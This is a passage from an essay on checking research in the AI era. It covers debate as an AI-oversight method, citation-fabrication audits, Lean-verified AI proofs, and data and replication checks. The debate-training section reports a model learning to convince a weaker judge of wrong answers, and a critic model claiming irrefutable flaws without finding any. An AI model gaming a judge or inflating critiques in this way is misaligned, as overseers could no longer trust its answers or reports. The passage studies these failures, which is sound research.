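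Results for AI judges are mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges instructed to imitate particular people were right 78.5 percent of the time after a COVID-19 debate. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance.

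Judges of both kinds can also be swayed by things other than the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people and debates about detective stories. Techniques such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

None of these experiments tests the obfuscated argument problem. Their debates were short, and a debater with the right answer could usually point to a specific flaw in the other side's argument, which the honest debater in the physics debates couldn't do.

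### Training with debate

The 2018 proposal was meant for training, where a model has many chances to discover what convinces the judge. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about long texts. Neither learned much, as the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the prover's average reward negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability of about one half.

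Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't show this, because models with 1 to 8 billion parameters may be too weak to break a claim down sensibly. The experiment also didn't include any arguments with hidden errors. The result does show that a proof about the best possible strategies doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

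Simpler forms of debate have worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6 percent. With a critic, its accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A model that learned from the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

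This worked only when the critic's replies were limited to at most 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary with the same title, report that even with the limit, besides pointing out errors, the critic wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. A critic can make that claim without locating an error, and a short limit leaves less room to explain a subtle error when there is one.

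Judges may not check what the critic writes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested pairs of models on code, logic and mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge was good enough to check the critic's reasoning. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. But the judges often seemed to adopt the critic's verdict. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap probably arises because critics make their mistakes on harder questions.

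In both studies, the judge could read a complete solution to a problem with a definite answer. An obfuscated argument would be too long for the judge to read in full, and the critic would be unable to point to a particular step as the flaw.

### What a failed search for errors shows

A reviewer who reads a long technical argument and can't name a faulty step has only weak evidence that there is none. The evidence is weaker when the reviewer was less likely to find an error if there was one. ProReviewer, for example, mentioned the flaw in 27 percent of papers with broken research logic. If half of all papers were flawed and it never objected to a sound one, a paper it passed without comment would still have a 42 percent chance of being flawed.

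For the same reason, an editor learns very little from "I found no errors" unless the reviewer also states which steps they checked and how. A reviewer who checked 20 of 100 steps could write the same sentence as one who checked all 100.

A reviewer can sometimes show that an argument is wrong without finding the error, just as a primality test can show that RSA-2048 isn't prime without finding its factors. The simplest way is to apply the argument's conclusion to a case where the answer is known. A referee who tried Hsu's criterion for nonlinear quantum theories on a suitable linear theory could have seen it fail, rejected the paper, and left Hsu to find the faulty step.

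A general feeling that there must be a mistake somewhere isn't enough, since a critic can say that about any long argument, including a correct one. An editor should ask the critic for a separate reason to think the argument is wrong. If there isn't one, the editor should ask the authors whether the conclusion would still hold if any one step were wrong. Authors of an empirical paper may be able to add a second line of evidence, but a mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so a person or a program has to check them all.

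## Checking references and proofs instead of reading the argument

An external check tests a paper against something outside its text, such as a reference database, raw data, running code or a proof checker. A proof checker's result, for example, doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. External checks work best on reference lists and in mathematics, but even there they test only part of what makes a paper sound.

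### Looking up references

GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, checked the citations in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the NeurIPS 2025 conference. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of these papers, or about 1 percent, although at least three reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero was promoting a citation-checking product at the time, but this conflict of interest matters less than usual because anyone can look up a citation and see whether the work exists.

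Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) report a larger audit, of biomedical papers, in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. They examined 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and called a reference fabricated if its title matched no existing publication. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references in these papers. These were the ones with a PubMed identifier, which points to a record in a large index of biomedical papers.

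Particle.news' *Lancet Audit* reports that the researchers compared the title in each reference with the record its identifier points to, and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a news page about withdrawn papers, adds that they used AI to distinguish invented titles from real ones that an author had abbreviated.

Suppose the yeast paper cites an article called "Protein levels and growth in laboratory yeast", but the identifier it gives leads to a study of kidney disease. The identifier may just have a typo. If no database contains the title either, the article is probably made up.

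The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference; in the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 did. The true numbers are probably higher, because the program skipped every reference without a PubMed identifier, which an invented article is less likely to have than a real one. Practical Neurology also notes that the researchers estimated how many of the flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones the program missed.

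Invented references tend to follow a few patterns, which the table illustrates with made-up examples.

| Pattern | In the yeast paper | What a search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Blended title | "Protein turnover and growth in wild yeast", assembled from the titles of two real articles | Both real articles, but not this one |
| Real researcher, invented article | A well-known yeast biologist appears as the author of something she never wrote | The biologist's other work |
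| Guessed first name | "J. Meyer" becomes "Julia Meyer", but the author is Jonas | The right article with a different author |
| Dead or unfinished identifier | A link that leads nowhere, or a number ending in "XXXX" | Nothing |

The third pattern wouldn't count as fabrication in the *Lancet* audit, because the title is real. GPTZero used a broader count, so the two audits' rates aren't comparable. Some inventions are much cruder, such as one NeurIPS paper's citation of work by "John Doe and Jane Smith".

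An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked the reference list, but it doesn't show who or what invented it. Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, and mention careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell papers) and deliberate misconduct as possibilities. An invented reference also doesn't show that the paper's conclusion is wrong. If the yeast researchers invent a source for the statement that brewers use yeast, their argument is unaffected, but if they invent the source for the reliability of their protein measurement method, every result in the paper is in doubt.

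About nine in ten of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. But the audit also found them in 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which can influence how doctors treat patients. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6 percent of the flagged papers, and never because of the references. However, ETV Bharat (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv can now ban authors for a year if there is clear proof, such as fabricated references, that they posted AI-generated text without checking it.

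Authors can avoid this by running the same search before they submit. That would be an improvement, but as more authors do it, a clean reference list will become weaker evidence about the rest of the paper.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Topaz and colleagues write that citing a source implies both that it exists and that it supports the claim. A database search checks only whether it exists. All the health claims in Missci cited real studies, and so did the headline about Facebook and grey matter.

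People misquote real sources without AI too. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* describes a history of the intelligent design movement whose author mistook a passage in a court ruling for a direct quotation from the biochemist Michael Behe. The ruling exists, so checking that the source was real would not have caught the error. The publisher withdrew the book and destroyed its stock.

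A cited paper may also have been retracted since it was published. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers. It referred to retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in only three. The model is old now, but the problem doesn't depend on the model, because a retracted paper still has a title, real authors and a working identifier. A reference check should therefore include whether the source has been retracted.

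Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work, because someone has to open the source. If the yeast paper cites a study of wild strains for the claim that the protein promotes growth, a reader may find that the study reported only a correlation, or measured a different protein. At ten minutes per source, 40 references would take almost seven hours, so it makes sense to start with the few that the main finding depends on and skip those that play no part in the argument.

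### What a proof checker guarantees

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

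About 45 percent of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the three withdrawn papers had none. This is weak evidence that the code prevents errors, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the papers had no code. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the code.

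In Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks that every step follows logically from the axioms or earlier theorems. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively at this level. For most theorems, this takes too many steps to do by hand. An argument with one false step among 100 would fail the kernel's check, even if neither side in a debate could find the flaw.

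If the kernel works properly and the code adds no assumptions, the formal statement is a theorem. Both conditions are fairly easy to test. Lean's "sorry" command lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and authors can also add axioms, but a program can list every use of either. The kernel has had bugs, including one that Lean's chief architect described in August 2026. Programmers have therefore written other kernels in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in all of them.

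The largest test so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed jointly with Claude, verification in Lean finished"), one independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in about three.

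Formal checking also no longer requires a specialist. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for checking one's own papers, which Taylor says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

### Checking that it is the right theorem

A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof is correct, but most readers would assume ordinary subtraction and take the statement to mean that 3 − 5 isn't negative, which is false.

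For the Riemann hypothesis, this was easy to rule out. Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a short statement of the hypothesis, and Alpöge proved exactly that statement, which was written by people with no stake in his proof. If the same AI writes both the statement and the proof of a new theorem, somebody has to read the statement and all the definitions it uses.

When Xena's article appeared in November, much of the code that OpenAI posted had not been checked this way. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the article quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the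 code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily think it did.

Experts can also disagree about whether a correct formal statement answers the original question. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. This is the first half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and were satisfied, though they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

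*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that OpenAI produced a weak kind of existence proof that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. Edward Witten, who helped to write the description, called the proof a "very important milestone". These views are compatible, since a result can be important without meeting the requirements for the prize. Checking the million lines of code again wouldn't help to decide whether the proof meets them.

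### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof in the paper may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple theorem. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Then p(x) is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was asked to write a false proof of this in Lean. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation would have trusted an argument that doesn't work.

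The Lean code also differs from the written proof in OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In one lemma, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest results in the Lean code need m + 5, so they are weaker, and they use a different calculation. Another estimate differs in both its result and its method.

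Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Whether the code matches the written proof hardly matters to someone who wants to know if the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the written lemma in another paper can't rely on the code to verify it.

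Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, and that the task is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop running. But people can still compare one lemma with one piece of code. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in this lemma, it found the missing derivative in less than four minutes. *Unit* (2026) suggests making such comparisons easier by giving each lemma in the text a counterpart in the code with the same name.

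A proof checker also doesn't test whether an argument is new or credits the right people. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems along with 249 pages of formal proof. Vidmar (2026) reports in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments in the proofs, which did not cite them.

### When the experts' answers were wrong

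Few results in physics have a formal proof, but a calculation can be checked against an answer that someone else already knows. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from experts in fields as different as fluid flow and quantum gravity. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. The answers are numbers that nobody could easily guess, and a program compares the AI's numbers with the experts'.

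With web access and the ability to write and run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. No model solved the one problem Astra missed, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. This is much harder than going from the equation to the curve.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' answers. When they went back to the experts, subtle errors turned up in the original solutions, and once the experts corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right. An editor who treated disagreement with a specialist as a sign of bad machine reasoning would have been wrong in every case but one.

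That is a good reason not to dismiss an unfamiliar derivation just because an expert would have got a different result. It doesn't show that Astra's reasoning was correct at every step, since the program graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another benchmark for theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is correct. Still, a match is much stronger evidence here than it was for the formula with π that reproduced the fine-structure constant, because that constant was public and these answers weren't.

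The answer key may still contain errors. The researchers rechecked solutions after disagreements with Astra, but they would probably have missed an error that Astra shared with an expert. Some of the experts had used AI to solve their own problems, so shared errors are possible.

### Explaining the paper on video

A correct result can also come from authors who don't understand it. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, is trying to deal with this at its 2027 meeting. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about a flood of submissions and speakers who can't answer basic questions.

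STOC now requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every submission. Its *Author Video Instructions* say that a visible human author has to explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. The author may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and can't use the video to correct an error or add a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

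The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions. Having one member of the 99-person committee watch each video would take 500 to 670 hours in total, or about five to seven hours per member, which is little time compared with checking the proofs.

The video tests whether an author understands the proof, not where the proof came from or whether it is sound. An author can give a clear talk about a false theorem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he was presenting his proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He might have had trouble with such a video in November, although his theorem is correct.

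Authors can also rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote for them, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recorded talk. Questions would make this much harder to get away with, because an author who had only memorised a script couldn't say what happens if one assumption changes. STOC calls the rule an experiment, and it is too early to know whether reviewers can tell from a video who understands a paper.

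### Data, code and repeated experiments

No proof checker can verify every step of an empirical paper. Readers have to use the data, the code and repeated experiments instead, each of which does part of that job. The table applies these checks to the yeast paper. The costs are rough guesses for a small study like this one.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
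| Recalculating the results from the raw data | The cultures with the most protein doubled every 110 minutes, not every 90 | Invented measurements that are consistent with the paper | Hours, if the authors share the data |
| Reading and running the code | The analysis leaves out the cultures on the lower shelf | A protein measurement that doesn't work | A day or more |
| Repeating the experiment with new cultures | The pattern disappears | The reason it disappeared | Weeks of laboratory work |

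Some checks take very little effort. In April 2026, the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a survey of 1,923 adults about AI and confidence at work. Sandra Grinschgl, a psychologist at the University of Bern, noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match their labels. She and two colleagues found further inconsistencies. According to Retraction Watch, the journal retracted the paper after its only author refused to share the data with the editors. The chart was enough to raise suspicion, but checking whether the results were right would have required the data.

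Inconsistent data don't always overturn a finding. A 2024 study in *Science* reported that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20 percent. The researchers later found inconsistencies in their dataset, and the journal published a warning. They say a new analysis supports the same conclusion. Nobody could have determined whether the inconsistencies changed the conclusion without the data.

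Recalculation, like a proof checker, shows only that the results follow from what the authors provided. Running the code can also fail as the Navier-Stokes proof did, if the program doesn't do what the paper describes. For instance, the yeast paper may say that the researchers compared cultures within each shelf, while the code pools them all. Someone has to check the code against the paper, and a model can help. A program that runs without errors is weaker evidence than a proof that Lean accepts, because its conclusion may be built in, as in the simulations Alami describes.

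Neither check shows that the experiment took place. Retraction Watch mentions a Princeton student who says she didn't conduct the experiments in her own paper, which a journal has since retracted. An editor could check whether the yeast researchers did their experiment by asking for dated laboratory notes, the original instrument files or a sample of the strain. The sample would be the most useful, because another laboratory could use it to measure the protein.

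Repeating the experiment is the only one of these checks that tests the claim about yeast directly and doesn't depend on the first team's records. It is also the hardest to interpret. If a second laboratory finds no link between the protein and growth, the first team may have invented its data, kept its yeast on a warmer shelf or been unlucky with one batch. Finding the link makes the claim more likely to be true, but the first team could still have invented its data and happened to reach the right conclusion.
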